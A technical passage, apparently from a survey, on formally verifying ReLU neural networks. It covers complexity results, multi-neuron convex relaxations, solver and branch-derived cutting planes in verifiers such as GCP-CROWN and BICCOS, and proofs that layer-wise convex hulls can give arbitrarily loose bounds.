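- −λ⁻ ≤ x⁻ ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ x⁺ ≤ λ⁺
- h1 = x⁺, h2 = −x⁻, y = 0.

This formulation is smaller than the one we started with, but we could write it down only because we already knew how the network behaves on each piece. In general, there can be exponentially many activation patterns. For the first MNIST network of Anderson and colleagues, the upper bound on their number is about 10^150.

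The number of inputs also limits the number of affine pieces. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, a network with d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n neurons has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) pieces. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, an algorithm can therefore go through all of them in polynomial time. This is practical for one or two inputs, but not for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The same paper proves that the problem is W[ℓ−1]-hard in the number of inputs, so the exponent has to grow with d under a standard assumption of parameterised complexity.

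The paper also derives a sharper lower bound, n to a power proportional to d, which would make the piece-by-piece search essentially optimal. This bound assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new algorithms take time 2^O(n log log n / √log n), whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Lower bounds that rest on the hypothesis, including this one, have therefore lost their support. The NP-hardness of verification never depended on the hypothesis and still holds, as does the W[ℓ−1]-hardness.

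Brunner and colleagues show that many of the affected bounds still hold with a slightly smaller exponent under an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, but each must be rederived from the size of its reduction. The refutation doesn't make verifiers faster in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type can't provide a speedup on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

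### Random noise in the weights

The networks in these arguments look contrived because their weights are round numbers like 1 and −1, and terms cancel exactly, as in h1 − h2 = x. Trained networks have untidy weights, so the hard cases might depend on coincidences that a little noise would destroy. Noise has this effect on the simplex method, which can take exponentially many steps on specially built linear programs but runs in expected polynomial time once random noise disturbs their coefficients.

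Soltanalian proved in July 2026 that exact verification has no such guarantee. In the model, an adversary picks a network, independent Gaussian noise is added to every weight and bias, and the running time is averaged over the noise. Unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time, no exact verifier runs in average time polynomial in the network's size, the precision of its numbers and the inverse of the noise level for every starting network. This holds even at a fixed noise level of 2^−11, about 0.0005, for networks with one hidden layer, inputs between 0 and 1, at most three inputs per neuron and original weights between −1 and 1.

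The proof translates a formula with m clauses of three terms each into a network with four neurons per clause. A term's value is x_i for a variable and 1 − x_i for its negation, where x_i is between 0 and 1. Three neurons output the amount by which each term exceeds ½, and the network multiplies these outputs by 2/3. The fourth outputs the amount by which the average of the three terms exceeds 1/3, and the network subtracts it. If all inputs are 0 or 1 and k terms are true, the first three neurons add k/3. The fourth subtracts (k − 1)/3 when k is at least 1, so a satisfied clause contributes exactly 1/3 and an unsatisfied clause contributes 0. Rounding each fractional input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the output, so the maximum is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied together.

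It is known to be NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied from formulas in which at most nine tenths can. The maximum output is m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second, a difference of at least m/30. The argument is robust because this difference grows with the formula. The noise also shifts the output by an amount proportional to m, but at this noise level the shift crosses the threshold halfway between the two values with probability at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on the noisy networks would therefore solve the original problem almost every time.

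The single-neuron relaxation can't distinguish the two cases. With every input at ½, it allows each of the first three neurons to output ¼. Their weighted sum is ½, the fourth neuron subtracts 1/6, and the clause contributes 1/3. So before any noise, the relaxation gives m/3 for every formula, as if all of them were satisfiable.

Soltanalian's theorem concerns the worst starting network and doesn't establish how hard typical trained networks are to verify. Noise may also help a particular verifier on a particular network. But coincidences among the weights are not the only reason exact verification is hard.

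## Constraints on several neurons and cuts from the whole network

No efficient description can be exact for every network, but a verifier can still add constraints that remove some of the false points. These constraints have to link several neurons to remove points that the single-neuron hulls allow.

### Joint hulls for small groups

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, relax k neurons of a layer together. They call the relaxation k-ReLU and the verifier built on it kPoly. In their example, two inputs between −1 and 1 feed the neurons

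- p = max(0, x1 + x2)
- q = max(0, x1 − x2)

and the task is to prove that p + 2q is at most 4. Let s and d be the two pre-activations. Both range from −2 to 2, so the triangles give p ≤ 1 + s/2 and q ≤ 1 + d/2. At the input (1, −1), these bounds allow p + 2q = 5.

The intervals for s and d leave out the fact that |s| + |d| is never more than 2. kPoly recovers it by also bounding the sums and differences of s and d. It then splits the resulting region into four pieces, one for each activation pattern of the two neurons, and computes the convex hull of the pieces in the space of s, d, p and q. One inequality of this hull is

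2p + 2q − s − d ≤ 2.

Since 2·max(0, s) − s equals |s|, this inequality is |s| + |d| ≤ 2 rewritten in terms of the outputs. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) describes the method as mapping additional bounds on the pre-activations to bounds on the outputs. The inequality simplifies to p + q ≤ 1 + x1, and adding q ≤ 1 + d/2 proves that p + 2q ≤ 4.

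The single-neuron hulls also prove this property, because they imply p ≤ 1 + x2, q ≤ 1 − x2 and q ≤ 2. But for p + q − x1, they allow a value of 2, at x = (0, 0) and p = q = 1, while the joint inequality gives the true maximum of 1. The hull for p allows p = 1 at x = (0, 0) because it averages the neuron's outputs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The hull for q allows q = 1 there because it averages the outputs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

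However, kPoly describes each neuron only through its pre-activation, not its individual inputs. If a layer has only one unstable neuron, kPoly relaxes it to the triangle, which allows the false output 0.25 at (1, 0) in the running example. So neither approach is always tighter, which fits the earlier experiments where kPoly and OptC2V certified similar numbers of images.

Constraints on pairs of neurons do not always give the exact bound. For example, if x1, x2 and x3 are between 0 and 1, the outputs of the neurons max(0, x1 − x2), max(0, x2 − x3) and max(0, x3 − x1) add up to the largest input minus the smallest, which is at most 1. When all inputs are ½, the triangles allow an output of ½ from each neuron, or 1.5 in total. The joint hulls of all three pairs also allow this, because for any two of the neurons the outputs (½, ½) are the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Only the joint hull of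 all three neurons gives the correct maximum of 1.

### What larger groups cost

For a group of k neurons, kPoly bounds every combination of the pre-activations with coefficients −1, 0 and 1, except the all-zero one, which gives 3^k − 1 bounds. The hull then has to cover 2^k activation patterns in 2k dimensions.

| Neurons per group | Bounds on the pre-activations | Activation patterns | Dimensions | Possible groups in a layer of 200 |
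|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 19,900 |
| 3 | 26 | 8 | 6 | 1.3 million |
| 4 | 80 | 16 | 8 | 65 million |
| 5 | 242 | 32 | 10 | 2.5 billion |

In the worst case, computing each hull takes time exponential in k. Singh and colleagues compute the hull directly for groups of two or three neurons. For larger groups, they compute the hulls of all subgroups of some smaller size and combine the resulting constraints.

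On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, the box containing all possible outputs at ε = 0.015 had a volume of 4.5 × 10^14 with the triangle relaxation, 5.1 × 10^7 with joint constraints on pairs of neurons, and 3.0 × 10^5 with joint constraints on groups of three. The volumes differ so much partly because the box has ten dimensions, one per class. The average width of a side (the tenth root of the volume) fell from about 29 to 5.9 and then to 3.5.

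In the basic version of k-ReLU, the groups don't overlap. kPoly groups together the neurons whose triangles have the largest area, since their relaxations can be tightened the most. But in a layer of 200 neurons, non-overlapping groups of three cover only about 1% of the possible pairs. PRIMA, a later method by Müller and colleagues, therefore uses overlapping groups, typically of three to five neurons. It first divides the layer into larger sets, then picks groups within each set and limits how many neurons any two groups may share.

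To handle so many groups, PRIMA approximates each hull. One can describe a polyhedron by its corners or by its inequalities. It is easy to form the hull of several pieces by merging their lists of corners, or their intersection by merging their lists of inequalities, but converting one description into the other is NP-hard in general. PRIMA's conversion takes polynomial time and is exact in low dimensions. In higher dimensions it may return a region that is too large, but it never excludes a true point. PRIMA also breaks the problem for each group into lower-dimensional steps. According to Müller and colleagues, these methods let it process up to 100 times as many groups, and it verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks.

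### Joint constraints in branch and bound

PRIMA passes its constraints to a linear programming solver, which is too slow for a search with thousands of branches. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) puts these constraints into bound propagation instead. Its verifier, MN-BaB, multiplies each joint constraint by a non-negative number and adds it to the bound, as β-CROWN does with the inequalities from splits.

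In the example above, suppose we maximise p + 2q and give the joint constraint the multiplier ½. We add ½(2 − 2p − 2q + s + d), which is never negative at a true point. The expression becomes q + 1 + x1, and replacing q by its upper line 1 + d/2 gives the exact bound of 4. Gradient steps tune the multipliers, as in β-CROWN.

MN-BaB also uses the multipliers to choose which neuron to split next. A large multiplier means that the constraint strongly affects the bound, so MN-BaB prioritizes neurons with large coefficients in such constraints. It can also adjust a split's expected improvement for the amount of computation the split will require.

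Ferrari and colleagues report gains in certified accuracy of up to 28% on challenging networks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), who developed a competing method, report less favourable results for MN-BaB in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*. On the four CIFAR-10 networks that MN-BaB could handle, it verified between 35% and 49% of the images with a limit of ten minutes per image. β-CROWN, which has no joint constraints, verified as many images on one of these networks and more on the other three.

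### Cuts from a mixed-integer solver

The constraints described so far involve a single neuron or a few neurons in one layer. A mixed-integer solver works on the whole model at once, so its cuts can combine variables, including binary ones, from any layers. Zhang and colleagues noticed that such a solver, given tight neuron bounds from α-CROWN, quickly settled some properties on which specialised verifiers timed out. It examined far fewer branches because it found strong cuts before branching.

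Their method, GCP-CROWN, lets bound propagation use these cuts. A cut can be any linear inequality in the pre-activations, the outputs and the binary variables z of all layers. As before, each cut has a non-negative multiplier. The terms with pre-activations and outputs only change the coefficients in the backward pass. The terms with z need a new rule, because ordinary bound propagation eliminates z in advance.

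Consider an unstable neuron whose output y has coefficient 1 in the expression we want to maximise, and suppose the cuts add a term −μz. The big-M formulation has two upper bounds on y, namely y ≤ f(x) − l(1 − z) and y ≤ uz. Taking them with weights a and 1 − a gives

y − μz ≤ a(f(x) − l) + ((1 − a)u + al − μ)·z.

The coefficient of z is zero when a = (u − μ)/(u − l). Without a cut, μ is 0 and a is the slope of the triangle's top edge, which gives the usual upper line. A cut on the binary variables changes the slope of this line. If the formula gives a value of a outside the range from 0 to 1, GCP-CROWN uses the nearer end of the range, and z then takes whichever of its two values gives the higher bound. Choosing each slope separately is fast, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the resulting bound may be weaker than the best one from a linear program with the same cuts.

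The cuts come from the commercial solver CPLEX, because Gurobi doesn't export its cuts. CPLEX runs on the CPU with branching switched off, while the search runs on the GPU and collects new cuts as they appear. CPLEX derives the cuts for the original problem, before any splits, so they hold in every branch. If CPLEX finds none, the verifier works exactly like β-CROWN. The search takes the easiest subproblems first, so that the hard ones can use the stronger cuts found later.

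The table shows the average time and number of branches for the three CIFAR-10 networks from the previous experiments with Active Set and β-CROWN. Each network has 100 properties, and the time limit is one hour.

| Method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 118 s; 208,018 | 78 s; 116,913 | 5.7 s; 41 |
| Gurobi with α-CROWN bounds | 336 s; 8,523 | 204 s; 2,030 | 77 s; 1,364 |
| GCP-CROWN | 4.1 s; 2,581 | 3.0 s; 2,095 | 3.9 s; 111 |

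GCP-CROWN solved all 300 properties. β-CROWN timed out on three for Base and two for Wide, and these timeouts account for most of its average time. Without them, its averages would be about 10 seconds for Base and 6 seconds for Wide. The cuts therefore helped most on a few very hard properties.

On oval21, a harder benchmark from the 2021 verification competition, at most 27 of the 30 instances could be verified, because attacks succeeded on the others. The best tools in that competition verified 11. GCP-CROWN verified 22 or 23 (the paper gives both numbers).

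Zhang and colleagues also examined the cuts for the 39 properties of this benchmark that fast incomplete methods could not prove. They used an average of 1,683 cuts per property. Before any branching, the bounds missed the required value by 2.54 on average, and the cuts reduced this gap by 0.51. Only four properties needed no branching with the cuts. A modest gain can still save a lot of work because it helps in every branch of the search.

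Of the 65,647 cuts, 99.5% involved variables from several layers, and all contained at least one binary variable. We can't tell from this how many cuts linked several neurons, because an inequality from the ideal formulation for a single first-layer neuron also combines the network's inputs with that neuron's output and its binary variable z.

### Cuts from finished branches

On large networks, the solver may not find any cuts in time. This happened with networks of 14 to 32 million parameters for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, photograph datasets with 100 and 200 classes. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) introduces BICCOS, a method that obtains cuts from the branch-and-bound search.

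Take the neurons p and q from above, add a third neuron r = max(0, x3) with x3 between −1 and 1, and suppose we want to prove that

p + q + 0.2r < 2.5.

The triangles allow 3.2. Suppose the search has split on r, p and q in this order and reaches the branch where all three are active. There the expression equals 2·x1 + 0.2·x3, which is at most 2.2, so the branch is safe. An ordinary verifier would now discard it and move on. BICCOS records that no counterexample can have all three neurons active:

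z_p + z_q + z_r ≤ 2.

In general, if a safe branch has the neurons in a set A active and those in a set B inactive, the cut is

Σ_A z_i − Σ_B z_i ≤ |A| − 1.

With binary values, the left side reaches |A| only if every neuron in A is active and every neuron in B is inactive, so the cut excludes exactly this combination.

In this form the cut is useless for the rest of the same search tree. Every other branch already has at least one of the three neurons in the opposite state, so it satisfies the cut automatically. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten it. If we let r vary again and keep only p and q active, r still adds at most 0.2, and the bound is still 2.2. The state of r was irrelevant, and we can drop it:

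z_p + z_q ≤ 1.

This cut implies the longer one, because z_r is at most 1. It also restricts the half of the tree where r is inactive. Since p ≤ 2z_p and q ≤ 2z_q, it gives p + q ≤ 2, so the whole expression is at most 2.2 even before any split. One safe branch has proved the property everywhere, whereas the search without cuts would need six. (The cuts of the ideal formulation would also have worked in this small case, because they imply p + q ≤ 2 as well.)

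In bound propagation, the new cut gets a multiplier μ between 0 and 2. The upper lines for p and q then have slope (2 − μ)/4 instead of ½, and the bound on p + q is 3 − μ/2, which falls from 3 to 2 as μ rises from 0 to 2.

The cut also removes inputs that the network can receive, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where both p and q are active. The search has already shown that all the removed inputs are safe, so any counterexample must satisfy the cut. The verifier can therefore use it in every branch, and in other search trees for the same property. But the cut isn't a valid inequality in the sense used for the other formulations, and it may remove counterexamples to a different property of the same network.

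For longer branches, trying every way to shorten a cut would take too long. BICCOS keeps the neurons whose split constraints have positive multipliers, since these contribute to the current bound. It ranks the others by how much the bound improved when the search split on them, and drops the lower half. Then it recomputes the bound with only the remaining splits, and keeps the shorter cut if the bound still proves safety. Zhou and colleagues did this once per safe branch in their experiments, during the first 40 rounds of the search.

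BICCOS explores the tree level by level because short branches give short cuts. Before the main search, it grows several small trees with different splits and shares the cuts among them. It then continues with the tree it has expanded most often.

Solvers for logical formulas have long learned from failed branches in a similar way, but BICCOS uses what it learns as a linear inequality, which can tighten the bound even in branches where none of the neurons involved has been split. On one small CIFAR-10 network, β-CROWN needed an average of 63,810 branches for the hard properties. The average fell to 28,559 with about 350 solver cuts per property, 18,614 with about 170 BICCOS cuts, and 9,903 with both kinds.

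### What the different constraints can guarantee

The table compares these constraints with the ideal formulation of a single neuron.

| Constraints | Variables they can link | How the verifier finds them | What they describe exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal formulation | Inputs, output and z of one neuron | Exact separation in linear time | The neuron over a box |
| k-ReLU | Pre-activations and outputs of k neurons in a layer | One hull per group, exponential in k | The group over an approximate input region |
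| PRIMA | The same | Approximate hulls in polynomial time | Small groups only |
| Solver cuts in GCP-CROWN | Any variables in the network | General heuristics, sometimes without result | No particular set |
| BICCOS | The z of any neurons | A by-product of safe branches | No particular set |

Only the ideal formulation has a fast and exact separation routine. If the routine finds no violated inequality, the family contains none, and a verifier can try another method. A mixed-integer solver may return no cuts because it ran out of time, even when violated ones exist.

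The broader constraints can remove errors that no single-neuron cut can. In the three-neuron network of the previous section, the single-neuron hulls of h1 = max(0, x) and h2 = max(0, −x) allowed points that violate h1 − h2 = x. The two pre-activations add up to 0, so k-ReLU with k = 2 recovers this equation.

### A layer whose joint hull is tractable

In special cases, a joint description of several neurons is exact and small. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, from July 2026, studies networks with one hidden layer in which each unstable neuron shares inputs with at most one other. Verification then splits into separate problems for single neurons and pairs, and the maximum for the network is the sum of their maxima plus a constant.

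A pair must meet two further conditions. The inputs they share have to enter both neurons through the same weighted sum t, apart from a factor. And whatever value t takes, each neuron must have enough inputs of its own to become either active or inactive. For example, the neurons

max(0, a + t) and max(0, c − t)

meet the conditions if a and c range from −2 to 2 and t from −1 to 1.

If we fix t at one end of its range, the neurons no longer share anything, and their joint hull is the product of two triangles. Every true point with t in between is a mixture of one point from each end. The value of t determines the weights (at t = 0, for example, each end has weight ½), so both neurons must use the same weights. The false points in the three-neuron network arose because each neuron could use a different mixture of inputs. That cannot happen here, so the two individual hulls, joined by the common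 value of t, give the exact joint hull.

The paper uses this to prove that a *semidefinite* relaxation, which allows quadratic as well as linear relations between the variables, gives the exact maximum for such networks. The result holds when the objective depends on each pair's inputs only through t and the neurons' own sums.

A fully connected layer with no zero weights and two or more unstable neurons never meets the conditions, because none of those neurons has inputs of its own. In a convolutional layer, most patches overlap with several others. The result therefore identifies a case where joint hulls are easy, but that case does not include ordinary image classifiers.

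### How much the leading verifiers gain from cuts

Zhou and colleagues ran β-CROWN with and without cuts on the same hardware and the same rule for choosing splits. The first four rows of the table show the number of verified instances, and the last row shows the average percentage over seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. On the smaller networks, the BICCOS column also includes solver cuts. The last column shows the upper limit set by successful attacks.

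| Benchmark | No cuts | Solver cuts | BICCOS | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, 2022 | 70 | 69 | 72 | 95 |
| CIFAR-100, 2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet, 2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |
| Seven smaller networks | 51.4% | 53.8% | 56.3% | 59.3% |

On the seven smaller networks, BICCOS closes about 60% of the gap between β-CROWN and the limit. On the large networks it closes between 8% and 23% of the gap, and β-CROWN without any cuts reaches at least 95% of BICCOS's total. The cuts may not account for all of these gains, because BICCOS also changes the search order and starts with several trees.

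The competition results are consistent with this. The verifier α,β-CROWN won in 2021, before it had general cuts. It also won in 2022 with GCP-CROWN, in 2023, and in 2024 with BICCOS, and Ladner and colleagues name it as the 2026 winner too. In 2022 it verified 25 of the 30 instances in a new sample from the oval21 benchmark, while MN-BaB, which uses joint constraints, came second with 19. Cuts have widened its lead on some benchmarks, but it was already ahead because of its fast bounds and branching.

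*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses linear constraints to shrink the input box and tighten the neurons' bounds in each branch, rather than adding them as cuts. If the search fixes the neuron in the running example as active, then x1 + x2 must be at least 1.5. Since neither input exceeds 1, both must be at least 0.5. The new box has a quarter of the original area, and the tighter bounds can improve every relaxation of the later neurons.

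Better branching can also improve verifiers. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, look two splits ahead for each of several candidate neurons before choosing one. They do this only near the top of the tree, where a poor choice affects the most branches. In the verifier Marabou, they score a split by how many other neurons it makes stable. If it stabilises *a* neurons in one half and *b* in the other, the score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1), so a split that stabilises five in each half (2.3) is better than one that stabilises nine and one (0.8). Lookahead solved up to 57% more instances in their tests on Marabou and α,β-CROWN.

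The simulated splits can also prove facts that hold in the whole tree. If a neuron is active in both halves of a split, it is active everywhere, so the verifier can fix it without branching on it. Davis and colleagues use this in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where tighter bounds on a neuron can change its lower line and make later bounds looser.

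## Proved limits of layer-by-layer and cross-layer convex hulls

Many ReLU networks can compute the same function, and a relaxation may be exact for one of them and loose for another. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give the example max(0, x) − max(0, x), which is 0 for every x. On [−1, 1], the triangle relaxation relaxes the two neurons separately, so it only bounds the difference between −½ and ½. A network that outputs the constant 0 avoids this error. But does every function that a ReLU network can compute have a network for which the relaxation is exact?

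### The maximum of two numbers

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* proves that for the triangle relaxation there is not, even for a function as simple as max(x1, x2). The obvious network for this function needs only one ReLU:

max(x1, x2) = x2 + y, with y = max(0, x1 − x2).

On the unit square, the pre-activation ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle gives y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. This bounds the output by (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which is 1.5 at the corner (1, 1), although the true maximum is 1. As in the running example, the triangle gives the same bound on y at this corner as at the centre of the square, because both points have the same pre-activation.

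By the theorem, no finite ReLU network for this function has exact triangle bounds on every box. Exact bounds on one particular box are easy to get. Let m be the output of the network above, and add a neuron so that the new output is 1 − max(0, 1 − m). On the unit square this is still the maximum of x1 and x2, and since a ReLU is never negative, the upper bound is now exactly 1. But on the smaller square [0, ½]², the added neuron is stable and has no effect, so the upper bound is 0.75, while the true maximum is 0.5.

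The proof focuses on the diagonal x1 = x2, where the function has its crease. A finite network has finitely many affine pieces, so there is a small square centred on the diagonal in which every neuron is either stable or switches exactly on the diagonal. The pre-activation of each unstable neuron is then a function of t = x1 − x2 that changes sign only at t = 0. Any sum of such neurons, and any ReLU applied to such a sum, equals γt + α·max(0, t) for some numbers γ and α. Replacing the sum or ReLU with this expression never loosens the triangle bounds. Repeating the replacement layer by layer leaves a linear function plus a single ReLU, which must be equivalent to x2 + max(0, x1 − x2). On a square with sides of length s, the bound for this simplified network is too high by s/2, so the bound for the original network is too high by at least s/2, however many neurons it has.

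This failure is surprising because the exact bound is easy to find. The function increases in both inputs, so its maximum on any box is at the upper corner.

With a single input, choosing the right network helps more. For every increasing or decreasing piecewise linear function, some network has exact bounds under plain interval arithmetic, but no network for |x| does. The triangle relaxation can also give exact bounds for convex functions such as |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), for which it gave the exact upper bound of 1 in an earlier example. A convex function with k kinks can be written with k ReLUs, each rising to the left or to the right of its kink, and the triangle bounds are exact for all 2^k choices. If the function has a flat segment, only one of these networks is exact under a version of DeepPoly that always uses the lower line y ≥ 0. For piecewise linear functions that are neither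 monotone nor convex, the paper leaves open whether some network has exact triangle bounds, but proves that some network with one hidden layer always has exact bounds under the exact layer hull.

### The same neuron with its inputs kept separate

The single-neuron hull removes the error in the maximum. The weights are 1 and −1, so Ľ = (0, 1) and Ŭ = (1, 0), and the theorem of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues gives two upper bounds:

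y ≤ x1 and y ≤ 1 − x2.

Adding x2 to the second inequality gives the exact bound x2 + y ≤ 1. The network's bounds are also exact on every other box, because its output is linear in x and y, and a linear function has the same maximum over the hull as over the true points.

This is consistent with the claim in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no single-neuron relaxation can be exact for the maximum, because "single-neuron" there refers only to relaxations of the ReLU as a function of its pre-activation, which excludes the hull of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues. Mao and colleagues use the term in the same way. Their weakest "multi-neuron" relaxation covers the output of one ReLU together with all the values that enter its layer, and it produces the same two inequalities for the maximum. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* defines a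 multi-neuron bound as one that involves several activations, so the classification depends on whether a neuron's inputs are the outputs of other neurons.

It is therefore safer to judge a relaxation by the variables it links than by its name. The k-ReLU relaxation is called multi-neuron, but for every k it still gives 1.5 for the maximum, because with only one unstable neuron it reduces to the triangle relaxation.

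Mao and colleagues extend the example to d inputs by taking the maximum of the first two, then the maximum of that result and the third, and so on. If u = max(x1, x2) is treated as a separate variable, the hull bounds it between 0 and 1. The pair (u, x3) then ranges over the unit square, so the same argument applies and the bound remains exactly 1. With triangles, the error grows at each step, giving bounds of 1.5 for two inputs, 1.9 for three and about 2.24 for four.

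### Exact hulls of whole layers

The maximum needed only one neuron's hull. Suppose we could compute the exact joint hull of every layer, which would be at least as tight as kPoly or PRIMA. The relaxation starts with the input region, computes the hull of the first layer's inputs and outputs, then computes the hull of the second layer over all the points that the first hull allows, and so on to the output.

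For a network with one hidden layer, this gives exact bounds, because the output is a linear function over a single hull. With two hidden layers it can fail. Up to a rescaling, Mao and colleagues prove this with the following network, whose input x is between −1 and 1:

- h1 = max(0, x + 1)
- h2 = max(0, 2x)
- y = 2|h1 − 1| + |h2 − 1|

Each absolute value stands for two ReLUs in the second layer.

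As x increases from −1 to 1, the point (h1, h2) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then turns and moves to (2, 2). The smallest value of y is 1. For negative x, the second term of y is 1 and the first is positive, so y is more than 1. For x between 0 and ½, the terms 2x and 1 − 2x add up to 1. For larger x, y = 4x − 1, which is more than 1.

The bent path isn't convex, and its hull contains the point (1, 1), halfway between the two ends. The network never produces this point, but the second layer's relaxation must allow it as an input. At (1, 1), all four ReLUs in the second layer output 0, so y = 0. The lower bound from exact layer hulls is therefore 0, although the true minimum is 1. In the earlier three-neuron network, a false point halfway between two true ones also caused an error, but an LP bound on the last pre-activation removed it. Here, no additional linear inequality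 on the first layer's inputs and outputs can remove the false point, because the relaxation already includes every valid one.

The second layer's constraints can't remove the false point either. They have to hold for every input that the first layer's relaxation allows, so adding them never shrinks the set of allowed values for h1 and h2. In general, if we cut a network in two at some layer, the relaxation's lower bound is at most the minimum of the second part over the convex hull of the first part's outputs, and its upper bound is at least the maximum over that hull.

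Mao and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.3) that for any input polytope with more than one point and any number T, there is a ReLU network whose lower bound from exact layer hulls is too low by at least T. They take a network whose error is 1 and multiply its output by T, which makes the error T. Changing the sign of the output gives the same result for upper bounds.

Scaling also stretches the range of the true outputs, but Mao and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large even relative to this range. We can see why by adding the neuron max(0, 1 − y) to the example. Since y is never below 1, this neuron always outputs 0, so the true range is a single value, but the relaxation still allows an output of 1 at the false point.

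Assuming P ≠ NP, the earlier complexity results rule out an efficient relaxation that is exact for every network. Theorem 3.3 does not need this assumption and would hold even if computing the hull of a layer took no time.

### Hulls that cover several layers

A relaxation that covers both hidden layers at once would exclude (1, 1), which never occurs. Mao and colleagues therefore consider hulls over every window of r consecutive layers. If the window covers the whole network, the bounds are exact. The remaining question is whether some smaller window, perhaps one that covers 90% of the layers, also always gives exact bounds.

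By their Theorem 4.2, for every fraction α below 1 and every T, there is a network of L layers on which the convex hulls over windows of αL layers give a bound that is wrong by at least T.

The proof inserts layers that only copy their inputs between the first and second parts of the network above. ReLUs can copy h1 and h2 because neither is ever negative, so max(0, h1) = h1 and max(0, h2) = h2. If the original network has four layers and each window covers 90% of the total, 46 copying layers are enough. The padded network then has 50 layers, and each window covers 45, too few to include layers from both original parts.

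To follow the false point through the network, we give every neuron in the first part the average of its values at x = −1 and x = 1. These values satisfy the constraints of any window that starts there, because the window's hull contains the average of two true runs. The copying layers pass (1, 1) along unchanged. A window that starts in the copying layers doesn't include the layers that produced this point, so its hull contains the point and whatever the second part computes from it. The output is again 0. The same construction works for every fixed fraction below 1, and for α = 0.99 it needs 500 layers.

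A verifier could handle this padded network by merging the copying layers before computing any hulls, since the copying neurons are all stable. But Mao and colleagues also prove the theorem for sigmoid, tanh and similar activation functions, where this kind of merging isn't possible. A sigmoid layer can't copy its input exactly, so the proof uses layers that keep the false point halfway between two true ones until it reaches the second part.

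They conclude that the single-neuron barrier should be called a "universal convex barrier". The name is a little too strong, because the convex hull of the whole network is also a convex relaxation and gives exact bounds. Their theorem covers relaxations whose windows leave out some fixed share of the layers. They classify kPoly and PRIMA as looser versions of layer hulls, so Theorem 3.3 applies to both. GCP-CROWN is a looser version of the whole-network hull. Its cuts can link any layers, so it is limited by the computation needed to find the right ones.

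Mao and colleagues have formalised their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

### Rewriting the network

Layer hulls can give exact bounds if we replace the network with a suitable one that computes the same function on the input polytope. Mao and colleagues prove that such a replacement exists for every network and every input polytope. Since ReLU networks can represent every continuous piecewise linear function, each such function has a network for which layer hulls are exact on a given polytope.

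Unfortunately, the construction uses the answer. It clips the output at its true minimum and maximum, which changes nothing for real inputs but removes false values. In the example, the true minimum is 1, so we can replace y with

1 + max(0, y − 1).

The new lower bound is 1, which is the true minimum, but we could only write down this network because we already knew that minimum. Knowing the minimum already solves the verification problem.

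Clipping doesn't require a strong relaxation, either. Plain interval arithmetic gives the same bound of 1 for the rewritten network, because it also uses the fact that a ReLU's output is never negative. The clipping construction therefore gives exact bounds on a fixed region even with weaker relaxations, although Mao and colleagues present the result as an advantage of multi-neuron ones. The impossibility result for the triangle relaxation instead concerns whether a single network can have exact bounds on every box.

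Mao and colleagues also describe a construction that doesn't use the answer. It copies the network's inputs through every hidden layer so that the last layer can use them. This isn't enough in general. In the example, h1 = x + 1 is already a copy of the input, yet the relaxation allows the false combination h1 = 1 and h2 = 1, and copying h1 to later layers doesn't remove it.

The network for the maximum of d numbers is better evidence that the choice of network matters. We can build it without knowing the answer, and the bounds follow from taking the convex hull of one neuron at a time. But it was built by hand for a function we understand completely, and the theorem gives no way to find a similar network for an image classifier.

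### Splitting the input region

Splitting the input region until the false points disappear also gives exact bounds. In the example, one split at x = 0 is enough. The first layer's outputs form the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0) for x ≤ 0, and the segment from (1, 0) to (2, 2) for x ≥ 0. A line segment is its own convex hull and neither segment contains (1, 1), so the layer hulls give the true minimum of 1.

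Mao and colleagues prove the general version. If we divide the input region into convex polytopes whose images at the pre-activations of every later layer and at the output are also convex polytopes, then layer hulls give exact bounds on each part. The smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound are then exact for the whole region. Such a division always exists because a network is affine on each of its finitely many pieces.

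In the worst case, an ordinary branch-and-bound search with triangles has to split until every neuron is stable, which means one part for each activation pattern. Layer hulls never need more parts than that and may need far fewer. For example, the chained network for the maximum of d numbers has 2^(d−1) activation patterns on the unit box (524,288 for d = 20), but layer hulls need only one part.

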